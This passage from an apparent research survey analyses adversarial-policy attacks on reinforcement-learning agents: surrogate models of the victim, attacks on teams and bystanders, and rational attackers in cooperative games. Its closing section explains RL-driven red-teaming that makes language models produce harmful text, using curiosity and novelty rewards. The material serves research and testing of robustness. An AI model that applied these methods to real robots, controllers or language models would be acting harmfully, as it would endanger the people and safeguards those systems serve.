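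On a live system, however, a tenfold saving in samples would matter greatly. On a public server that allowed 100 games a day, the 40,000 or more games that AP-MARL needs for one adversary would take over a year, and five adversaries would take more than five years. On a physical robot that makes 20 decisions a second, IMAP's 5 million steps would take 69 hours without a break, and each successful attack might damage the robot.

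Selecting an adversary also takes samples. Testing five adversaries over 1,000 games each would take another 50 days on the same server. An attacker could use only 100 games each, but the standard error of each win rate could then be as high as 5 percentage points, making the attacker more likely to pick the wrong adversary.

The kind of sample also matters when an attacker has to avoid detection. The Misalign attack on teams needs only recordings, and using up to 100,000 recorded steps instead of 1,000 did not consistently improve it. IMAP's budget is thousands of times larger than 1,000 steps, but it counts steps of practice attacks on a live victim. Each practice attack gives the victim's owner a chance to notice, whereas passive recording may leave no trace.

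### A protocol for reporting an attack

Comparing two methods on one task, with ten seeds per method and 5 million steps per seed, takes 100 million steps. At Gleave and colleagues' speed, this would take about 40 hours on four cores, so the following protocol is practical for a small comparison in a simulator.

1. Before training, choose the victims, the attacker's reward, the step budget, the success threshold and the checkpoint to test. Give every method the same number of tuning trials.
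2. Run the victim without an attack in the same setup. Rerun each baseline with its original reward and settings, and investigate any large gap from the published score before changing the reward.
3. Train at least ten adversaries for each method and victim. Use the spread in these runs to calculate whether the comparison needs more, and publish the score of every run.
4. Test each adversary on the same number of new episodes, at least 100. If the paper reports the best adversary, test it again on episodes that played no part in the selection.
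5. Report the mean with a 95% interval over seeds, and correct the intervals when comparing many methods or tasks.
6. Report how many runs reached the threshold, with a Wilson interval, and the median number of steps they took. Count the other runs as failures at the full budget.
7. Report the expected best of $k$ runs for the same $k$ and the same total steps. If a method has several versions, include the steps spent on all of them.
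8. List the total steps, including tuning and discarded runs, along with the hardware and hours. Separate simulator steps from steps on a live victim, and practice attacks from passive recordings.

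## What a surrogate model would add

An attacker that plays millions of time steps against a victim also records how the victim acts at each step. AP-MARL and IMAP do not train a model to predict these actions. An attacker that did could compute gradients through this surrogate model, find the moments when the victim reacts most to its opponent, or estimate the victim's chance of winning from any state.

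### Copying the victim's policy

Wu and colleagues built such a copy for You Shall Not Pass and for a simulated game of Pong. Their attacker trains two small networks alongside its own policy. The network $F$ imitates the victim's policy, predicting the victim's action $a^\nu_t$ from its observation $o^\nu_t$. The network $H$ predicts the victim's next observation from its current observation and both players' actions. Training repeats these steps:

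1. The attacker plays a batch of games against the real victim and records the victim's observations, both players' actions and the rewards.
2. It fits $F$ and $H$ to the batch. The loss ignores errors below a small tolerance and squares whatever exceeds it.
3. For each recorded step, it takes the action that its updated policy would now choose. $H$ predicts what the victim would have observed next, $\hat o^\nu_{t+1}$, and $F$ predicts how the victim would have responded, $\hat a^\nu_{t+1}$.
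4. It compares these predictions with what really happened:

$$L_{\text{ad}} = \lVert \hat a^\nu_{t+1} - a^\nu_{t+1}\rVert_1 - \lVert \hat o^\nu_{t+1} - o^\nu_{t+1}\rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute changes in all entries.

5. It updates its policy to increase PPO's usual objective plus $\lambda_t L_{\text{ad}}$.

The new term rewards the attacker for small movements that provoke large reactions. If a movement changes the victim's observation by 0.2 in total and its action by 0.5, the term is 0.3. If the action changes by only 0.1, the term is −0.1. The idea is that a well-trained victim usually acts close to its best, so a large change in its action will probably be for the worse.

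Because $F$ and $H$ belong to the attacker, it can calculate the gradient of this term and see how each change to its movement would alter the victim's response. With PPO alone, the attacker has to try many movements to find out which ones lead to wins.

The weight $\lambda_t$ depends on how much the victim is reacting to its opponent at that moment. The attacker computes the gradient of $F$ with respect to the observation and adds up the results for each entry, which gives a vector of importance scores $\tilde g_t$. A mask $M$ is 1 for entries that describe the attacker and 0 for all others. Then

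$$I_t = \lVert F(o^\nu_t) - F(o^\nu_t \odot \tilde g_t \odot M)\rVert_\infty, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{1}{1+I_t},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ takes the largest difference. The second use of $F$ gives the action the copy would choose if it saw only its opponent, scaled by importance. If this is almost the action it chooses with the full observation, $I_t$ is near 0 and the weight is near 1. If the two actions differ by 3, the weight drops to 0.25.

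### What the copy gained

Wu and colleagues trained their attack and AP-MARL eight times each, with the same PPO settings.

| Measure | AP-MARL | With the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate in You Shall Not Pass | about 50% | about 60% |
| Win rate in Pong | about 90% | about 100% |
| Steps to a 50% win rate in You Shall Not Pass | 20 million | 11 million |
| Steps to a 50% win rate in Pong | 1.3 million | 1.0 million |

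Zheng and colleagues are too dismissive in calling the improvement marginal, since they compared results from two different experiments. In the only experiment that ran both methods, the gap was 10 points, and the surrogate nearly halved the number of steps in You Shall Not Pass. The evidence for the gain is still thin, because eight runs per method can reliably detect a 10-point difference only if the standard deviation between runs is about 7 points or less.

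Nearly all of the gain came from timing. With a constant weight in place of $\lambda_t$, the attack still used both networks but won about 50% of games, no more than AP-MARL. With random importance scores, it won only about 40%. In You Shall Not Pass, it also did worse than AP-MARL when it measured the changes in observation and action with squared distances, so using a surrogate badly can be worse than not using one.

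Wu and colleagues also replaced $F$ with the victim's actual policy network, and the win rates stayed about the same in both games. Errors in the imitation therefore did no visible harm to this method.

The surrogate required no extra games, because $F$ and $H$ learn from games that PPO needs anyway. It did require more computation, more settings to choose, and access to the victim's observations and actions at every step. Wu and colleagues argue that players can see what their opponents do, which is true of a Pong paddle moving up. In You Shall Not Pass, however, the victim's observation has 380 numbers, including contact forces on its body, and its action is a set of 17 joint commands. An attacker watching from outside would have to infer many of these, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the attack harder. Zheng and colleagues say this threat model is the same as theirs,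 but the attacker in IMAP receives only the state, not the victim's actions.

### Estimating the victim's value function

Gong and colleagues combined a surrogate with curiosity. Zheng and colleagues cite their 76% win rate in You Shall Not Pass but rule the method out as a baseline, on the grounds that it needs the value function from the victim's training. This is a mistake. Gong and colleagues never read the victim's value function; they train their own network $V$ to minimise

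$$\left(V(s_t) - \left[r^\nu_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})\right]\right)^2,$$

which pushes the estimate for each state towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. But the formula contains $r^\nu_t$, the victim's reward. Gong and colleagues assume that the attacker knows this reward and consider the assumption compatible with a black-box attack, because information about an environment is usually public. Under the stricter definition that IMAP uses, it is not. Zheng and colleagues were therefore right to say that the method breaks their threat model, but for the wrong reason.

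The difference matters little in a zero-sum game where the only reward is for winning, because the attacker can work out the victim's reward from its own. The surrogate is also largely redundant in such a game. $V$ estimates how well the victim will do against the current attacker, and the attacker's PPO value network already estimates the negative of that. In a game with intermediate rewards, such as StarCraft II, the victim's reward gives the attacker extra information.

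The attacker uses $V$ to decide which states count as new. The network's second-to-last layer condenses each state into 256 numbers useful for predicting the victim's return. Gong and colleagues feed these numbers into RND, the curiosity bonus based on prediction errors. The attacker then gets a smaller bonus for unusual details that don't affect who wins, such as an odd elbow angle.

They started from the method of Guo and colleagues, then added RND on the raw observations, and finally RND on the surrogate's features. The table gives win rates averaged over five seeds.

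| Game | No curiosity | Curiosity on raw observations | Curiosity on surrogate features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 76% | 79% | 84% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| Sumo Humans | 43% | 44% | 46% |
| Sumo Ants | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Run To Goal Ants | 3% | 10% | 27% |
| StarCraft II | 96% | 96% | 96% |

Gong and colleagues report that the surrogate's features improved the win rate by an average of 5.8 points, which is correct for the five robot games. With StarCraft II included, the average is 4.8. More than half of the total gain comes from Run To Goal Ants, in which two four-legged robots start face to face and the first to reach the finish line wins. Without that game, the average is 2.4 points.

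All three versions in the experiment train a network to estimate the victim's value, because Guo and colleagues' method uses one in its objective. Only the last version also uses that network to guide exploration, so the experiment does not compare attacks with and without a surrogate. The improvement may have little to do with the victim, since any learned summary of the state could be a better input for RND than hundreds of raw numbers. Running RND on the features of the attacker's own value network would test this without a surrogate.

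### Reading the victim's internal state

Even a perfect surrogate would give the attacker no more information than the victim's own network, so white-box attacks give a rough upper bound on what a surrogate could add. Casper and colleagues compared black-box and white-box attacks in Google Research Football, a simulated game in which each agent controls a team of 11 players. They trained 20 victims for 50 million steps each, then trained four kinds of attacker against them for another 50 million. The black-box attacker saw only the game. At each step, the second kind also saw the victim's action probabilities and value estimate, the third also saw the activations of the victim's last hidden layer, and the fourth also saw all of these.

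All three white-box attackers beat the black-box one. The two that read the activations did as well after 5 million steps as the black-box attacker did after 50 million, and they were still ahead at the end.

In theory, the activations should not make the best possible attack stronger, because the victim computes them from the current state of the game, which the attacker also sees. With enough training, an attacker could work out everything relevant for itself. The tenfold saving shows that PPO is far from doing so within 50 million steps.

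A surrogate would probably save less. A good imitation can reproduce the victim's action probabilities, but its hidden layers need not resemble the victim's. The attacker that saw only the victim's action probabilities and value estimate improved less than those that read its activations. Casper and colleagues suggest future work on attacks that use a learned model of the victim.

The benefit was smaller in their other experiments. They trained attackers to make GPT-2, a small language model, produce toxic text by altering its activations. Attackers that could also read the activations learned faster, but after 150,000 steps they did no better than those that could not. Even the "black-box" attackers had far more than black-box access, since they could alter the activations. In a separate test, training a simulated robot against a white-box adversary made it no more robust than training it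 against a black-box one.

### Weaknesses the copy does not share

Imitation errors did little harm in the experiments of Wu and colleagues because their attacker kept playing against the real victim. If a movement chosen using the copy didn't work, the attacker lost games and PPO made that movement less likely. An attack developed entirely on a substitute model doesn't get this correction.

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures the loss for observation attacks. The substitute is an agent that the attacker trains on the same task, possibly with a different algorithm. The paper's own attack, AAT, uses a transformer to choose each perturbation based on the earlier ones. The table shows a victim's scores in the Atari game Breakout, where it earns 356 points without an attack.

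| Attack | Computed on the victim | Computed on a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 34 | 118 |
| PA-AD | 46 | 98 |
| TSGE | 6 | 44 |
| EDGE | 43 | 57 |
| AAT | 7 | 28 |

Every attack in the table became weaker, though all still removed at least two-thirds of the score. He and colleagues attribute the decline to a mismatch between the substitute's gradients and the way the victim makes decisions, and to perturbations that overfit to the substitute. Every attack in the black-box tests used a substitute, so the results don't show how an attack trained directly on the victim's behaviour would have compared.

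The 2021 tests of SA-RL come closer to such a comparison. They included both MAD, which uses the victim's own gradients, and Snooping, which runs MAD on a copy of the victim. On the Ant, MAD removed 69% of the reward when computed on the victim and 36% when computed on the copy. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, attacks computed on the copy worked at least as well as those computed on the victim. SA-RL, which uses no copy, beat Snooping on all four robots, but it had the advantage of practising against the victim.

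A copy made from recordings of normal play may also fail to react to an attack as the victim would. The runner in You Shall Not Pass falls when its opponent lies on the ground, but no normal blocker does that, so the recordings would not show the runner's reaction. The copy might fall too, or it might run straight past. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by refitting the copy to each new batch of attacks.

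Small errors also accumulate. If a copy chooses a different action from the victim in 1% of steps, the chance that it matches the victim throughout a 500-step game is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. Each difference can lead to a state that the recordings don't cover, where the copy is even less reliable. An attacker that trains against the copy will also tend to seek out such states, because it can't distinguish a mistake that only the copy makes from a weakness of the victim.

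### Attacking a victim that cannot be queried

Some attackers cannot practise against the victim before the attack. The victim may be a robot inside a closed factory, or an opponent the attacker meets only once. Reinforcement learning requires practice, so these attackers have to train against a surrogate model to use it. They could instead send random noise or fixed patterns, but these do not target any particular weakness.

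*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* shows how little information about the victim can be enough. The attacker starts with 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour, or 6,000 time steps, and builds three models. The first, $f$, learns from the recordings how actions change the next observation. The second, $\hat c$, learns to tell states in the recordings from states that the attacker's own agent reaches, and gives the latter a higher score. The third is the policy $\pi$ of that agent, which practises the task while avoiding states with high scores. To attack, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximises

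$$\hat c\left(f\left(o_t,\ \pi(o_t+\delta)\right)\right).$$

The attacker searches for a false observation that would make its own agent take an action leading somewhere a safe controller would not go. It takes 25 gradient steps through the three models, then sends the resulting observation to the victim.

The experiments covered five simulated driving and drone tasks, each with three perturbation limits. In 12 of the 15 combinations, the attack caused more safety violations than any other attack with the same access. In seven of those 12, it also beat attacks that could use the victim's estimates of future reward and safety cost. Those seven results are more impressive, because some of the attacks with the same access were only random perturbations.

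The attacker needs a matching environment and the task's reward to train its own agent. The method also suits its goal of causing safety violations, because safe demonstrations show which states a careful controller avoids. Such demonstrations would be less help in finding a posture that makes an opponent fall over.

An attacker may be able to play only a limited number of games against the victim. The surrogate of Wu and colleagues doesn't solve this problem. Their attack used 11 million steps in You Shall Not Pass, which is at least 22,000 games, or 220 days on a server that allows 100 games a day. An attacker limited to a few hundred games would have to do most of its training against the surrogate, where imitation errors matter most.

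### When going without a surrogate costs little

If the attacker has a simulator and can run the victim freely, a surrogate is mostly a convenience. The 9 million steps that Wu and colleagues saved in You Shall Not Pass would take under four hours at AP-MARL's reported speed. An attacker could probably match their 10-point gain by training five adversaries and keeping the best. This takes five times as many steps but requires no knowledge of the victim's observations or actions.

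Lacking a surrogate hurts an attacker more when it must choose thousands of numbers at once, as in attacks on camera images. The learned critic in *SEBA* gave it a large advantage over SA-RL in such attacks, though part of that advantage may have come from access to the victim's reward.

A surrogate may also help when the attacker rarely wins and so has little to learn from. In Run To Goal Ants, an attacker trained with curiosity about raw observations won 10% of games, and a tester who stopped there would have missed an attack that wins 27%. Before building a model of the victim, however, the tester could try curiosity about the features of the attacker's own value network, which requires no further access.

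## Attacks on teams, in games with shared interests, and on language models

A team of agents can often make up for one member's mistake, so an attacker may have to mislead several victims at once. The attacker may control an opposing team, a member of the victims' own team, or a bystander that takes no part in their task.

### What changes when the victim is a team

Attacking a team whose joint policy is fixed can be turned into a learning problem, just as attacking one frozen victim can. Five victims with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, but the attacker does not have to add up their probabilities, because the simulator samples one joint action at each time step.

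An attacker has a harder time learning which behaviour worked against a team, because it sees one outcome for the whole team and the victims react to each other as well as to the attacker. In many team environments, each agent also sees only its surroundings. An attacker that controls several agents with different views has to get them to cooperate, so the problem no longer has a single decision-maker.

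*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) exploits the way teammates help each other. The attack forces one agent to take the action that the team's value function rates lowest. Over the next few steps, it does the same to the teammates whose own value estimates shifted most in response, since they are the most likely to help. The attack is not black-box, because it reads the team's value functions and overwrites actions directly. But it exposed failures in teams trained to withstand attacks on one agent at a time.

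### An attacker inside the team

In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained one member of a team to mislead its teammates. The attacker receives the full simulator state during training but only its own observations during the attack. It never sees the victims' networks or rewards. Its own training reward depends on things an onlooker could measure: casualties in StarCraft II, the forward speed of a robot whose joints belong to different agents, or the distance between robots that are supposed to gather.

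The AMI method does use a surrogate model, a network trained to predict each victim's next action from the current state and all agents' current actions. The attacker gets extra reward for influencing these predicted actions.

An obvious measure of influence is mutual information, which is how much the attacker's action $a_t$ reveals about a victim's next action $b_{t+1}$:

$$I = H(b_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathbf{b}_t) - H(b_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \mathbf{b}_t).$$

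Both entropies $H$ measure the uncertainty about the victim's next action, given the state $s_t$ and all the victims' current actions $\mathbf{b}_t$. Only the second also takes the attacker's action into account. Suppose a victim normally fires at the nearest enemy, but picks one of two enemies at random after the attacker makes a certain odd move. An attacker that always makes this move disrupts the victim every time, but both entropies are $\ln 2$, so the mutual information is zero.

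Li and colleagues therefore kept only the first entropy. Since confusing a victim doesn't always hurt the team, they also replaced "as uncertain as possible" with a specific target. A second reinforcement learning agent proposes a target action $\tau_i$ for each victim $i$ at every step, and PPO trains this agent to raise the attacker's reward. The attacker then maximises

$$r_t + \lambda \sum_i d(\hat{p}_i, \tau_i),$$

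where $\hat{p}_i$ is the network's prediction for victim $i$, averaged over the attacker's possible actions, and $d$ is larger when the prediction is closer to the target. The second agent plays no part once training is over.

AMI did better than AP-MARL, two of its successors and an adapted observation attack in 10 of 12 simulated tasks, with five training runs per method. In a StarCraft II battle between 10 and 11 marines, the attacker split its team into two groups that reached the enemy at different times. The victims also scattered their fire instead of killing enemies one by one. Both parts of the influence reward helped the attack. On a simulated HalfCheetah, AMI with full mutual information did worse than AP-MARL, which has no influence reward. Setting $\lambda$ too high also weakened the attack, possibly because it made the attacker rely too much on an imperfect model of its victims.

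Li and colleagues then moved the attack from the simulator to ten small wheeled robots whose task was to gather in one place. Under AMI, one victim left the group to join the adversary, whereas under the other attacks the adversary drove away and the rest gathered as usual. Over ten trials per method, AMI's reward was significantly higher than every other attack's, although most victims still gathered.

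### The missing teammate

An attacker that takes over a team member also deprives the team of that member's help. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* objects that AMI's results do not show whether the victims fail because the attacker influences them or because they have lost an ally. In that paper's experiments, making one team member act at random was enough to raise the failure rate sharply.

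The objection is right about the total damage, which includes the effect of losing a teammate. In the battle of 10 against 11, a defector leaves nine marines to fight eleven. The attacker in that battle also walked up to the enemy and was killed, which probably counted towards the allied losses it was rewarded for. However, every attack that Li and colleagues compared took over the same agent, so losing that ally cannot explain why AMI outperformed the others. Nor can it explain why a robot followed the adversary away from its group. Replacing the adversary with an idle or random teammate would measure the damage from losing one member, and any further damage would be due to the attack.

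### Opponents that see only part of the game

An opposing team of attackers leaves the victims' team intact but may not see all its members. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai et al., 2024) studies attackers whose view is limited by chance (an obstacle or a faulty sensor), by distance, or by regions that hide whoever is inside. The attackers know how many victims there are and can play against them repeatedly, but they know nothing else about the victims and do not train a model of them.

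SUB-PLAY divides the game into subgames according to how many victims an agent can see. Against three victims, there are four subgames, for zero, one, two and three visible victims. Each subgame has its own policy, and during the attack every agent switches to the policy for the number of victims it currently sees.

Some subgames come up much less often than others. If each of three victims is visible with probability $\mu = 0.75$, the chance of seeing exactly $k$ of them is

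$$\binom{3}{k}\, 0.75^k\, 0.25^{3-k},$$

or 42% for three, 42% for two, 14% for one and under 2% for none. The last policy would have almost nothing to learn from. SUB-PLAY therefore copies experience between subgames, and copies more of it to subgames that are rare and to those that are close in number. In one case from the paper, the four subgames took up 4%, 8%, 24% and 65% of the time. By its formula, a step with one visible victim has an 84% chance of also going to the subgame with none, and a step with three visible victims a 59% chance.

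Ma and colleagues tested the attack in two simple pursuit games in which the victims are predators and the attacker controls faster prey. The score combines how often the predators catch the prey and how often they collide with it. The baseline is the victims' score against prey that moves in a straight line until it hits something. Under attack, the victims kept 52% of that score when the attacker's view was limited at random, 56% when it was limited by distance and 59% when it was limited by a forest. The reported margins over AP-MARL imply that the victims kept about 64%, 65% and 73% against AP-MARL in the same three conditions.

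An ablation shows where this lead came from. The figures are the share of games in which three predators caught one of two prey, so lower is better for the attacker.

| Version of the attack | Each victim hidden 25% of the time | Sight limited to a distance of 2 | Forest hides agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-MARL, adapted to teams | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Subgames only | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Subgames and shared experience | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
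| Subgames, keeping the best version of each policy | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| All three | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

Dividing the game into subgames weakened SUB-PLAY's attack unless the subgames shared experience. In the forest, most of the gain came from testing each policy during training and keeping its best version. AP-MARL could do the same, so part of SUB-PLAY's lead over it may have little to do with partial observation.

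SUB-PLAY's attack also worked when the attacker, which controlled the prey, could not see the predators. Against one team of predators, the catch rate was 0.64 with every predator hidden and 0.63 with every predator visible, compared with about 0.9 for the simple prey. SUB-PLAY's prey had learned to flee to the edge of the map at full speed, which requires little knowledge of where the predators are. Predators with a hand-written strategy still caught it slightly more often than the simple prey. The learned predators apparently had a weakness at the edge of the map that an attacker could find by trial and error without seeing them.

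Training took about 2.4% as long as the victims' own training, or roughly twice as long as AP-MARL.

### Bystanders

A bystander, such as another car on the same motorway, shares the victims' environment but has no stake in their task and does not interact with them directly. The neutral-agent attack assumes that the attacker can place such agents and see what is near them. The attacker does not see the victims' observations, actions or rewards, or the full state of the game during play, but it learns what happened to the victims at the end of each episode.

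With only a final result to learn from, the attackers need some way to judge their earlier actions. The method trains an LSTM, a network with memory, to read the attackers' observations and output a reward $M_t$ for each step. The loss compares the sum of these rewards with the total $R$ that the attackers earned, which is large if the victims failed and zero if they succeeded:

$$L = \left(R - \sum_t M_t\right)^2.$$

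The loss constrains only the sum of the values assigned to the steps. If a failure is worth 10, the network can assign 1 to each of ten steps or all 10 to the last step, and the loss is zero either way. The attackers learn faster only if the network happens to assign credit to the steps that led to the failure.

The method has no surrogate model of the victims, because the LSTM estimates the attackers' rewards, and QMIX, the algorithm that trains the attackers, learns their action values. The paper's discussion describes the training objective as based partly on estimates of the victims' action-value functions, but the equations do not support this.

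On four StarCraft II maps, the victims' win rate fell from 95–100% to 10% or less. It fell from 100% to 12% for three cars on a motorway and from 72% to 28% for one car at an intersection. The paper's text describes a drop from at least 95% to at most 10% in every scenario, but its driving results contradict this. With two attackers on a map with eight marines per side, training with the estimated rewards converged after 2 million episodes, compared with 18 million for a conventional attack reward.

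An objection similar to the lost-teammate one applies here. Three extra cars at an intersection may cause trouble however they drive, and these figures compare the attack only with no attack. Comparing it with the same number of neutral agents acting at random would show how much of the damage comes from what the attackers learned.

| Attack | Attacker's position | What it receives in training | Model of the victims |
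|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | Member of the victims' team | Full state, all actions, its own reward | Yes, of their next actions |
| SUB-PLAY | Opposing team | Partial observations, its own reward | No |
| Neutral-agent attack | Bystander | Partial observations, the final result | No |

### When the attacker can always ruin the game

In a cooperative game all players share one reward, so an attacker can lower its partner's reward by refusing to cooperate. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage, meaning that the attacker acts against its own interest in the game. Every victim fails against such an attacker, so the failure reveals nothing about any particular victim.

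They illustrate the problem with a small game in which the victim picks a row, the attacker picks a column, and both receive the same payoff. The following payoffs reproduce the values they give.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the victim always plays A. An attacker that minimises the victim's reward plays E, and the victim gets −1. The victim would get −1 against E whatever it played, so training against this attacker would teach it nothing.

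Column D is more informative. It gives the victim 0, but a partner that expected the victim to play B would have good reason to choose D. The victim could do better against such a partner by playing B more often.

Lauffer and colleagues turn this distinction into a constraint. The attacker's policy must be a best response to at least one policy that its partner might have:

$$\min_{\pi_\alpha} U_\nu(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_\alpha \in \text{BR}(\pi') \text{ for some } \pi'.$$

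Here $U_\nu$ is the victim's expected return, and $\text{BR}(\pi')$ is the set of policies that earn the attacker the most reward in the game when its partner plays $\pi'$. If the partner plays A with probability $p$, column C earns $p$, column D earns $1-p$ and column E earns −1. At least one of C and D always earns 0.5 or more, so E is never a best response and the constraint rules it out. D is a best response whenever $p$ is at most 0.5, so the attacker may play it.

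A victim that keeps learning against this attacker ends up playing A and B equally often, which earns 0.5 against both C and D. In a zero-sum game the constraint has no effect, because the most damaging attack is already a best response to the victim.

The constraint can be too weak if taken literally. In some kitchens in the cooking game Overcooked, one cook must pass ingredients to the other. If the first cook never passes anything, the reward is zero whatever the second cook does, so every policy for the second cook, including sabotage, is a best response. Whether an attack avoids sabotage in such games depends on how the algorithm enforces the constraint.

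### Training a rational attacker

The algorithm, rational policy gradient, adds a third agent called the manipulator. The attacker never tries to hurt the victim. It learns to cooperate with the manipulator, and the manipulator chooses its own behaviour so that the habits the attacker picks up will fail with the victim. One update works as follows:

1. Copy the attacker's network.
2. Let the copy play with the manipulator and take one or more gradient steps to increase its own reward.
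3. Let the updated copy play with the frozen victim and record the victim's reward.
4. Change the manipulator's parameters to lower that reward, using gradients that pass back through the copy's learning steps.
5. Let the real attacker play with the manipulator and take one ordinary step towards a higher reward.

After training, only the attacker is used against the victim. The attacker learns by increasing its reward, so a manipulator that made every action worthless would give it nothing to learn and could not steer it into sabotage. The attacker also spends a small part of its training trying to cooperate with the victim itself. Otherwise, the two might fail together only because the attacker had never trained with such a partner.

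The gradients pass through the attacker and the manipulator, not the victim. In a fully cooperative game the victim's reward is also the attacker's, so the method appears to need only black-box access and no surrogate model. However, gradients through another agent's learning are noisy, so the method needs large batches of play. Lauffer and colleagues also have no proof that the attacker converges to a rational policy.

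### A team reward of 4.6 against 240

In Overcooked, two cooks fill a pot, wait for the soup, and plate and deliver it. Lauffer and colleagues attacked an agent that had trained by self-play in a cramped kitchen. The agent earned a team reward of 240 when paired with a copy of itself, but 4.6 when paired with the rational attacker. The victim's policy relied on both cooks moving clockwise around each other, but the attacker had learned to go anticlockwise, so they blocked each other.

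The evidence that the attack was rational is that the attacker goes anticlockwise, which works well with a partner that does the same. The low score alone would not prove it, because two methods for training diverse partners produced agents that earned 1.25 and 2 with each other in the same kitchen by standing in front of the plates. An attack report should therefore include the attacker's score with a compatible partner.

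Lauffer and colleagues also tried an attack whose objective includes this comparison. It trains another agent, the antagonist, to cooperate with the attacker, and rewards the manipulator for the gap between the antagonist's result and the victim's. In the matrix game, if the victim plays A, column E has a gap of 0 because no agent can do well against it. Column D has a gap of 1 because an antagonist that plays B earns 1 and the victim earns 0. The rationality constraint is still useful in longer games, where an attacker might recognise the victim and sabotage only that partnership.

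The difference mattered in a game where two agents collect coins and earn a point for matching colours. The table gives the average reward of four victims, with the method used to train each one in brackets.

| Victim | In training | AP-MARL | Rational attack | Rational attack with antagonist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Diverse partners (AD-RPG) | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
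| Rational adversary (AT-RPG) | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Rational adversary and antagonist (PAIRED-RPG) | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

AP-MARL reduced every victim's reward to zero by collecting no coins, so its results did not distinguish robust victims from fragile ones. The plain rational attack barely affected the self-play victim, but the version with an antagonist removed most of that victim's reward. A tester who ran only the plain version would have ranked the self-play victim joint first, although it did worst of the four against the version with an antagonist.

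### Language models that write the attacker's reward

Jiang and colleagues trained attackers with rewards written by GPT-4o, both in the robot games and on three motorway tasks. On the motorway tasks, these attackers succeeded in 51% to 53% of episodes, compared with 27% to 33% for AP-MARL. The rewards can change as the attacker improves. In Sumo Humans, the reward stressed balance early in training and aggression once the attacker began to win. The method tests four candidate rewards in each of four rounds, which adds 16 short training runs before the main one. The samples from those runs should count toward the total the attack uses.

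A second stage looks for critical states, in which a bad action by the victim does the most harm. A selector network decides at each step whether the victim acts normally or takes a random action. It learns to lower the victim's total reward while keeping the number of random actions within set limits. In Sumo Humans, the victim failed in 65% of games with no random actions, 68% with random actions at random times, and 88% with random actions at times the selector chose. The attacker then trains further, and in the selected states it gets extra reward when small changes to the victim's observation lead to large changes in the victim's action.

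This stage needs more access than the first, which uses only a description of the task and the victim's observations. The attacker must override the victim's actions and measure the victim's reward, although Jiang and colleagues state in their threat model that the attacker cannot modify the victim's actions. A developer has this access, and so does an attacker that runs a copy of the victim in its own simulator, but a player on a game server does not.

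The second stage also helps less, adding 3 to 7 percentage points across six environments. Random actions reveal when a mistake would badly hurt the victim, but an opponent may be unable to provoke one at those moments.

### Language models as victims

Language models can also be victims. In red-teaming, testers look for prompts that make a model produce harmful text, so that its developer can fix the problem. Reinforcement learning automates this search. A red-team model writes a test prompt $x$, the victim answers with a text $y$, and a classifier scores the answer's harmfulness as $R(y)$. The attacker needs only the victim's answers. Each episode is a single exchange, and the score is usually more informative than a success signal because it can show that one failed prompt came closer than another to producing harmful text.

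The difficulty is that the red-team model tends to find a few prompts that work and repeat them. The usual objective maximises the score minus a penalty for straying from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which keeps the prompts fluent:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(y) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right].$$

If $\bar{R}(x)$ is the average score of the victim's answers to $x$, the best policy is

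$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{\bar{R}(x)/\beta}.$$

If two prompts are equally likely under the reference model and score 0.9 and 0.8, the best policy with $\beta = 0.01$ chooses the first about 22,000 times as often as the second, although a developer would want to know about both. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio falls to 2.7. The larger penalty restores variety by making the red-team model behave more like the reference model, but this can make most tests fail. If harmless prompts scoring 0 are together a million times as likely under the reference model as prompts scoring 0.9, fewer than 1% of the tests will succeed.

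*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a way to get variety without relying on the penalty. It adds two terms to the objective:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(y) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\right].$$

The term with $\lambda_E$ is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for choosing its prompts less predictably. This bonus does not depend on earlier prompts, so a model could earn it by endlessly rewording one test. The novelty rewards $B_i$ prevent this by favoring prompts that differ from earlier ones, with each reward using a different measure of difference. They serve the same purpose as the coverage bonuses in IMAP.

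Suppose novelty runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.5. A prompt that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 1.4 the first time and close to 0.9 after many repetitions. An untried prompt that scores 0.6 gets 1.1, so the model moves on to it. An untried prompt that does nothing gets only 0.5, which is less than the repeated prompt still gets. If the weight were above 0.9, the ineffective prompt would get more than the repeated one, and the model would drift towards unusual but harmless prompts.

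Later methods differ in where they apply the bonus. DiveR-CT rewards the novelty of a whole prompt, while CALM rewards it state by state as the model writes. *RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of training, found that the two gave comparable results, though CALM found effective prompts more efficiently and DiveR-CT found more varied ones. Both balanced harmfulness and diversity better than PPO without a novelty reward.

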